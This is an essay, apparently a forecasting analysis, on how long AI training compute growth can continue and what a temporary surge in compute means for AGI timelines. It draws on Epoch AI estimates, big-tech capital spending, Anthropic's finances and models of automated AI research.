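Carey was right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.5 months, and so were Lohn and Musser. If it had, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 900 times as much as Grok 4.

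Alex Lyzhov had already declared the trend over in 2021. According to Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. Getting back on the trend would have required training a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion.

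Epoch AI's later estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute is much lower. Using it removes this slowdown, but also removes most of the evidence that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. The fast trend either ended around 2018 or was never that fast.

Training compute kept growing at the slower pace, doubling about every six months. In 2022 Epoch AI redid Carey's calculation with this doubling time and got a very different answer. Growth could continue for about another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly hardware improved. Epoch AI gave the shortest of these estimates a weight of 75%.

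| Forecast | Doubling time assumed | Predicted end of the trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 3.5 months | Early 2022 to mid-2028 | Over by about 2018, long before the money ran out |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 3.4 months | By early 2025, perhaps already | Right about this trend, but slower growth continued |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 6 months | About 2030, 2034 or 2040 | Undecided |

Epoch AI's projection has so far been too low. It put the largest model of 2025 at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶, but Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. For 2030 it projected about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹. Developers could now reach the central figure by increasing training compute about 2.5 times a year, half the recent rate.

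The early forecasts were right about the trend, but partly for the wrong reasons. Carey expected it to end when companies could no longer afford it, but GPT-3 cost thousands of times less than that limit. Carey did say that the dates were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner. Still, a shortage of money at companies the size of Google wasn't what held back the largest projects after 2017.

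Lohn and Musser's other two constraints, cost and traffic between processors, also turned out to be looser than they looked. Grok 4's estimated cost is about $85 per petaFLOPS-day, less than a fifth of their price from three and a half years earlier. The price fell faster than in their most optimistic case, though the comparison is rough because the chips and kinds of arithmetic differ. Traffic between processors didn't stop xAI from training Grok 3 on Colossus, a cluster with more than 100,000 GPUs.

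Both papers also treated existing budgets as a guide to what companies would pay. Amazon expects about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than the limit Carey set for the American government. Only part of that pays for AI, and the total is not the price of a single training run, so nobody has yet tested the $20 billion ceiling. But a company that spends $220 billion a year could afford a $20 billion run. Carey's ceiling for companies was probably about ten times too low, but at the assumed growth rate, raising it tenfold would let growth continue for little more than an extra year.

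### Clusters, power plants and factories

A training run requires far more money up front than the run itself costs, because someone has to buy the hardware first. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about twenty times as much to buy as the training run. At the same ratio, a $20 billion training run would need $400 billion worth of hardware, though the owner could use it again for other work.

Hardware on that scale also takes a long time to build. Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to go from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, for different sizes of investment.

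| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Get chip factories to expand | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

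Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time. Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They will probably pay for a tenfold increase and wait to see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

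That five-year delay is a guess that depends on another guess. Lead times vary widely. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while Meta expects to spend four to five years on Hyperion, a data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add only four months. Developers can also start applying for permits before they have the money. Investors might not wait for revenue if benchmarks became a good guide to what a model would earn.

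Since then OpenAI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Brockman's testimony that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts low double digits for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI will need about ten more in two years. American power plants of up to one gigawatt have historically taken two to six years to build.

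Some signs suggest that construction is already holding companies back. Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first part of 2026, after years of mostly falling computing prices.

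### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's increased about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the total because it started with a small share. At the end of 2025 it used perhaps 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%.

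AI companies can't increase their compute faster than the world's total for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third a year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of AI chips.

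To keep quadrupling, they would then need the whole industry to quadruple. Chips are getting cheaper, but Epoch AI calculates that total capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's annual output. If it started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of present American GDP.

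Developers could also draw on the compute they use for inference and research. Even if a company's total compute grew more slowly, it could keep increasing its largest training run fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. That would leave less compute for experiments and for customers, who pay for much of the rest of the compute.

None of these limits would stop progress outright. If spending stayed constant, the stock of chips would still grow for years, because companies would add new ones faster than old ones wore out, and each generation would be better than the last. The growth rate would probably fall gradually, perhaps beginning between 2028 and 2030.

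### Company spending in late 2026

Capital spending has kept growing so far. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from a forecast of about $640 billion in January. These totals include Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. Google's owner, Alphabet, has also committed to $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations.

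Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, up 37% from $730 billion in 2026. That would be a slowdown, because their spending roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026, growing by about 70% a year. With chips improving by 30% to 50% a year for the same money, the companies would add about 1.8 to 2.1 times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026, well short of the fourfold growth that the leading developers are used to.

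The companies are also running out of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. An extra $270 billion of capital spending in 2027 would be more than four times the $62 billion, so they would have to earn much more, borrow, or sell shares to fund it.

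Shareholders have begun to object to the spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the worst day in the company's history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slow growth in its search business contributed to the fall. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% later the same day after its earnings missed expectations. Microsoft's had risen about 4% the day before on news of 48% growth in revenue from Azure, its cloud service. Investors seem willing to accept the spending when they can see it producing revenue.

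### Does revenue answer the objection?

Customers now pay for much of the AI boom, which is the best reply to critics who say it is only spending, funded by investors who will eventually lose patience. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company spent nearly $10 billion of that on compute and infrastructure.

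The reply is stronger than it would have been a year or two ago. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's IPO filing, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. Investors' money has therefore not been the main source of Anthropic's growth so far.

The third quarter was less comfortable. Revenue grew by 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144%. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed mainly the compute that it buys on short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the bill for it at $5 billion. A charge of $2 billion for matching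 employees' donations also contributed, and without it the company would have made an operating profit. (The net loss of $23.3 billion sounds alarming, but most of it is an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.)

So the physical and financial limits are connected. Anthropic loses money partly because computing power is scarce, and it has tried to solve the shortage by committing to buy much more. Its commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

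Investors were still willing to provide money in November. Anthropic offered 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The offering and the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit that the company had at the end of September would together cover about a quarter of the $895 billion.

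Future customers have to pay for most of the rest. If the commitments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To keep compute at its present share of revenue, it would need annual sales of about $150 billion. Reaching that would take little more than six months at 47% growth a quarter, or about two years at 10%, and neither rate is absurd. The commitments look dangerous mainly if growth nearly stops or prices collapse. Price cuts and discounts already reduced revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter.

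The revenue of the cloud companies is weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so part of the growth in cloud sales is the AI developers' own spending counted a second time. What matters is how much people outside the industry pay for AI, and Anthropic's whole revenue is still less than a tenth of what the four big companies invest each year. (The comparison is a little unfair. Other developers have revenue too, and Alphabet expects its servers to last six years.)

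Revenue growth is good evidence against the claim that nobody wants what AI spending produces. It doesn't refute the argument that growth in inputs must end, because revenue is also limited by the size of the economy. Anthropic's sales equal about 0.2% of American GDP. If they kept growing 47% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, they would equal all of it in about four years.

Carey noted the exception in 2018, and Epoch AI repeated it in 2026. AI could make the economy grow much faster, and the ceiling would then rise along with the spending. Someone who already expects AGI by 2030 can reasonably expect this, but it would be circular to treat the growth of compute as evidence that AGI is near and then rely on AGI to keep compute growing.

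## What would a temporary surge in inputs mean for when AGI arrives?

Spending on compute can't keep growing at its present rate, but the surge can still matter for AGI timelines. Developers keep whatever progress they make during the surge, and AGI might arrive before it ends.

Suppose the compute needed for AGI is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 10 OOM above today's level. Each OOM then has a 10% chance of containing the required amount. If compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year for five years and by 0.2 OOM a year after that, the chance of AGI is 6% a year during the surge and 2% a year afterwards. Without the surge, it is 2% a year throughout.

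| Years from now | OOM added, with surge | OOM added, without | Chance of AGI by then, with surge | Chance by then, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 30% |
| 25 | 7 | 5 | 70% | 50% |

From the fifth year on, developers are 2 OOM ahead of where they would have been without the surge, which is ten years of growth at the slow rate. They reach an even chance of AGI in 15 years instead of 25. The surge saves less time if AGI turns out to be close. If AGI needs only one more OOM, it arrives in 20 months instead of five years.

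The annual chances above are estimated from today. If AGI has not arrived by the end of the five-year surge, 3 of the 10 OOM have been ruled out, so the chance of AGI in the sixth year is 2 in 70, or 2.9%. The chance for the fifth year, given no AGI in the first four, was 6 in 76, or 7.9%. The annual chance falls by almost two-thirds when the surge ends, but it is still slightly higher than the 2.2% it would have been without the surge.

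Something similar can happen within one company. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos may have beaten the trend because of an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, so it may be about five times as large. If so, Anthropic got some of its future progress early, and it couldn't repeat such an increase with every model.

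### What the even spread assumes

The example assumes 10 OOM is enough. Someone who sees a 30% chance that it isn't would multiply every probability in the table by 0.7, but the lead would still be ten years.

A more important assumption is that results depend on how much compute developers have, not on how fast they got it. If that is right, falling returns weaken the argument less than one might expect. If each further OOM is less likely to produce AGI than the last, the annual chance of AGI shrinks, but developers still reach every level of compute beyond the first 3 OOM ten years sooner than they would have without the surge.

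The lead shrinks if growing quickly itself lowers the returns to compute, for example because researchers need time to learn how to use so much of it. If each OOM added during the surge is worth half as much as one added slowly, five years of fast growth are worth 1.5 OOM, and the lead is 0.5 OOM, or two and a half years. If each is worth a third as much, the lead disappears.

Better methods also reduce the time that a surge saves. If algorithmic efficiency improves by 0.5 OOM a year regardless of compute growth, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year without the surge and closes a 2 OOM gap in less than three years. The time saved therefore depends heavily on whether methods would keep improving at the same rate once compute slowed down.

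### AGI by around 2030, or slower progress

Benjamin Todd expects compute and methods to slow down together. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he wrote for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, he concludes that we will probably "either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly".

The compute available for training and running AI is tripling every year, and Todd expects the main trends to hold until at least 2028. After that, chip supply becomes a problem. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already uses about half of its most advanced capacity for them. Once they take up nearly all of it, further growth requires new factories, which need machines that only ASML can make. ASML might be able to support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute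 would grow by about 50% (0.18 OOM) a year, almost exactly as fast as training compute grew before 2010.

Todd estimates that two years' worth of progress would then take three to five years. The supply of researchers will also run short. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the field can't keep adding staff that fast for long. If growth in staff and compute both slow dramatically, two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years.

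Todd's either/or is easy to agree with because it gives no odds. It also holds in the example above, where 70% of the probability lies *after* the surge. The more important question is how likely AGI is before the slowdown, which Todd addresses by extrapolating current trends. Frontier AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year and more than triples annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $10 trillion in four years, which Todd thinks would require something close to AGI, though Todd calls the $10 trillion an order-of-magnitude guess. Extrapolating METR's time horizons gives a similar date, with AI completing month-long tasks 80% of the time in 2028.

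Barring a major pause, Todd gives a 40% chance to transformative AI arriving in the next few years, 30% to a middle scenario in which it arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. His numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If "the next few years" ends with 2029, they imply a chance of roughly 15% a year until then, and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035 if it hasn't arrived by then. That is a much smaller drop than "AGI by 2030 or a slowdown" might suggest, partly because systems that were nearly transformative by 2029 could still become so soon afterwards.

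One of several objections to the argument is that the bottlenecks may not hold. Todd concedes that if a shortage of chip-making machines or power plants were all that kept AI companies from trillions of dollars of revenue, they might find a way round it. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC's capital spending over the past five years came to only $150 billion. If they did get round the shortage, the surge could last well beyond 2030.

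Another is to doubt that the surge will reach AGI. Todd considers this the best case against AGI by 2030. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but much professional work is long, vague and dependent on context. If coding is half of an engineer's job, making it ten times faster doesn't quite double what the engineer gets done. In that case, AI would remain a very good tool, but its revenue would level off and investment would slow.

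Todd replies that AI is improving quickly at messy tasks too, and that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks it studied. Todd's own forecasts have been too cautious. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026. But mathematics is checkable work, where the sceptics are willing to concede rapid progress, so this miss is weak evidence about progress on other kinds of work.

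Even if growth in compute slows, progress may not have to slow as much. *METR Time Horizons* raises this possibility, because capabilities sped up in 2024 without a matching acceleration in compute.

### Why slower compute might mean slower methods

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon *h* depends on effective compute:

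*h* = *F*(*C* × *E*),

where *C* is training compute, *E* is algorithmic efficiency and *F* is some smooth function. They also assume that efficiency improves only through experiments that use compute:

d*E*/d*t* ∝ *R*^λ × *E*^(1 − β),

where *R* is the compute that developers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better.

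Dividing by *E* shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *R*^λ ÷ *E*^β. More experiments raise this rate, and past improvements lower it. The two effects cancel out when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, and with compute growing as fast as it has, efficiency growth settles close to that rate within months. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's compute, the result is

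growth of *h* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same.

Whitfill and colleagues then use the fact that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If both rates were constant, γ must have been constant too. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. More compute in this model allows both larger training runs and more of the experiments that improve methods. In the surge example, the model would restore the full ten-year lead, because efficiency would no longer catch up by itself.

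They used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same methods. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for how well each model's size matched its amount of training data. The data covered about four orders of magnitude. They don't treat the test as decisive, because they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and the largest models fell somewhat below the line.

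The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute to 2030, in which growth continues at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. In the forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require has to happen after the slowdown.

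| Milestone | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, with returns to compute falling | 7 years |

In the last row, γ can decline as compute grows. The largest Llama and Qwen models showed hints of this decline. Each milestone then needs more compute, so more of the increase in compute has to come during the slow period.

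### Was growth really constant?

The derivation depends on steady growth in horizons up to 2025, which METR's newer data don't show. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's figures from its revised set of tasks, on which horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) but every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The two intervals are barely separate, but the longer period includes the fast years since 2023, so the difference between growth before and after 2023 is larger than these figures show.

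Horizons therefore began to grow at least 1.5 times as fast, but nobody has found a similar acceleration in total training compute. Either γ or λ/β must have risen, or an input missing from the equation must have grown. Reinforcement learning and longer answers could have raised γ or λ/β, or they could be the missing input.

The acceleration changes the forecast a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. A horizon of one month of work, about 167 hours, is 6.2 doublings longer. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach it in early 2029, as in the forecast without a slowdown. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach it in late 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and the four-year delay would disappear. AI would still not reach tasks that take people a year or more until after the slowdown begins.

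That assumes the faster pace lasts. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, considers a temporary surge. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, then returned to doubling every seven months, they would be about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. Developers would gain a permanent lead of about two years without raising their spending any faster than before. The author expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. A commenter thought growth in horizons at 80% reliability had already slowed, since it seemed to have returned to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3. The ECI, though, showed no slowdown by June 2026.

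So the exact proportionality is doubtful over any period in which developers find a new way to use compute. It is more plausible in other periods, where the Llama and Qwen results support it. A forecaster can reasonably expect slower compute growth to slow progress without trusting the estimated delays to be accurate to within a few years.

### Could automated research take over?

The main reply to Todd and to Whitfill and colleagues is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. If so, methods could keep improving quickly after spending slows. Todd takes this possibility seriously and describes a race between AI's growing ability to do research and the shortage of chips and researchers.

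In their main equation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute for experiments improves methods, so a million extra researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. They say their forecast is meant to hold only until a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software fast enough to keep accelerating without more hardware.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same equation as Whitfill and colleagues, but with research labour in place of compute. Once AI does all the research, better software has the same effect as more researchers. If the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to *E*, then efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^(λ − β). This rate rises with *E* if λ/β is greater than 1, and falls if it is less than 1.

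Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With average values for the three areas, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But two of the three uncertainty ranges include values below 1, and at those values the acceleration would fade out.

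There is a particular reason to distrust these estimates here. They come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and some improvements in method help only in very large training runs. Chan and colleagues warn that λ/β would therefore be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly, which is exactly the situation in which automated research would have to replace it. (Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training.)

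Tadepalli treats the number of AI systems doing research and the range of work they can do as separate problems. If AI takes less compute to run but can't do certain research tasks, people have to do those tasks, which slows the rest of the research. If AI learns to do more tasks but takes just as much compute to run, developers have to spread the same compute over more work. Progress can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough.

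In Tadepalli's central estimate, the range of tasks grows more than three times as fast as self-sustaining progress requires, but efficiency barely meets its condition, with a ratio of 1.07 against a threshold of 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. The result depends mainly on how quickly efficiency improves. Progress sustains itself in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

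This can't settle the dispute with Whitfill and colleagues, because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and omits the compute for their experiments, which is the only thing that improves methods in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for experiment compute. In their main version it substitutes easily, so more AI researchers could keep progress going. In a second version, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models, it hardly substitutes at all. The two versions lead to opposite conclusions, and both use limited data on research compute and wages.

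### Automation without an explosion

Automated research could also offset part of a slowdown without runaway acceleration. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model better methods as the product of both labour (weighted 0.67) and experimental compute (weighted 0.33), with λ/β of about 0.95. If human staff keeps growing as before, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

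The same figures give a rough answer for AI staff. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers rises with both compute and efficiency. If *g* is the growth of efficiency and compute grows by 0.2 OOM a year, then in the long run

*g* = 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.67 × *g*),

which gives about 0.52 OOM a year. Effective compute would grow by 0.72 OOM a year. With compute growing by 0.6 OOM a year and no automation, the main model gives 1.17. So progress would fall to about 62% of its old pace, whereas without automation it would fall to a third. If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would gradually fade even with full automation, because 0.95 × 0.67 is well below 1. (This leaves out the one-time gain from suddenly having far more researchers, which could be large.)

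Whitfill isn't certain that compute will be a limit. In a July 2026 note for METR, he and Tom Cunningham list bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration, including data, experiments and the compute for training and running models. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Thomas Kwa, in another note for METR, argues from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. If METR is also right that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, then progress probably depends on more than compute for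 experiments. But Anthropic's compute was still growing very fast at the time, so this is weak evidence of what AI researchers could do without that growth.

We need better evidence on how much methods improve when compute doesn't grow. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AIs that do research. It would also help to know how often a method that works in a small experiment still works in a frontier model. If it usually does, these AIs could make progress with little compute. Otherwise, they would spend much of their time waiting for large experiments.

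### If the surge ends without AGI

If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, forecasters should gradually lower their estimate of its annual probability, since growth in compute will probably slow over several years. The simplest method is to assign probabilities of AGI to amounts of compute, as Davidson did, and calculate the dates from the growth rate of compute.

As in Davidson's model, the failures are only weak evidence. Someone might start with a 30% chance that 10 more OOM of compute won't be enough for AGI, and spread the other 70% evenly over those 10 OOM. After 3 OOM without AGI, the 30% rises to 38%. If compute then grows by 0.2 OOM in the following year, the chance of AGI that year is 1.8%, down from 5% in the last year of the surge. The fall is entirely due to slower growth. If compute had grown by another 0.6 OOM, the chance would have risen slightly, to 5.3%, because the failures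 also leave fewer OOM in which AGI could arrive.

How far to lower the annual chance of AGI then depends on whether the efficiency of methods also grows more slowly. If efficiency keeps growing by 0.5 OOM a year while compute growth slows from 0.6 to 0.2 OOM a year, effective compute still grows at 64% of its old rate, and the annual chance should fall by only about a third. If efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, the annual chance should fall by two-thirds. A few years of data after the slowdown would probably be enough to tell which case holds.
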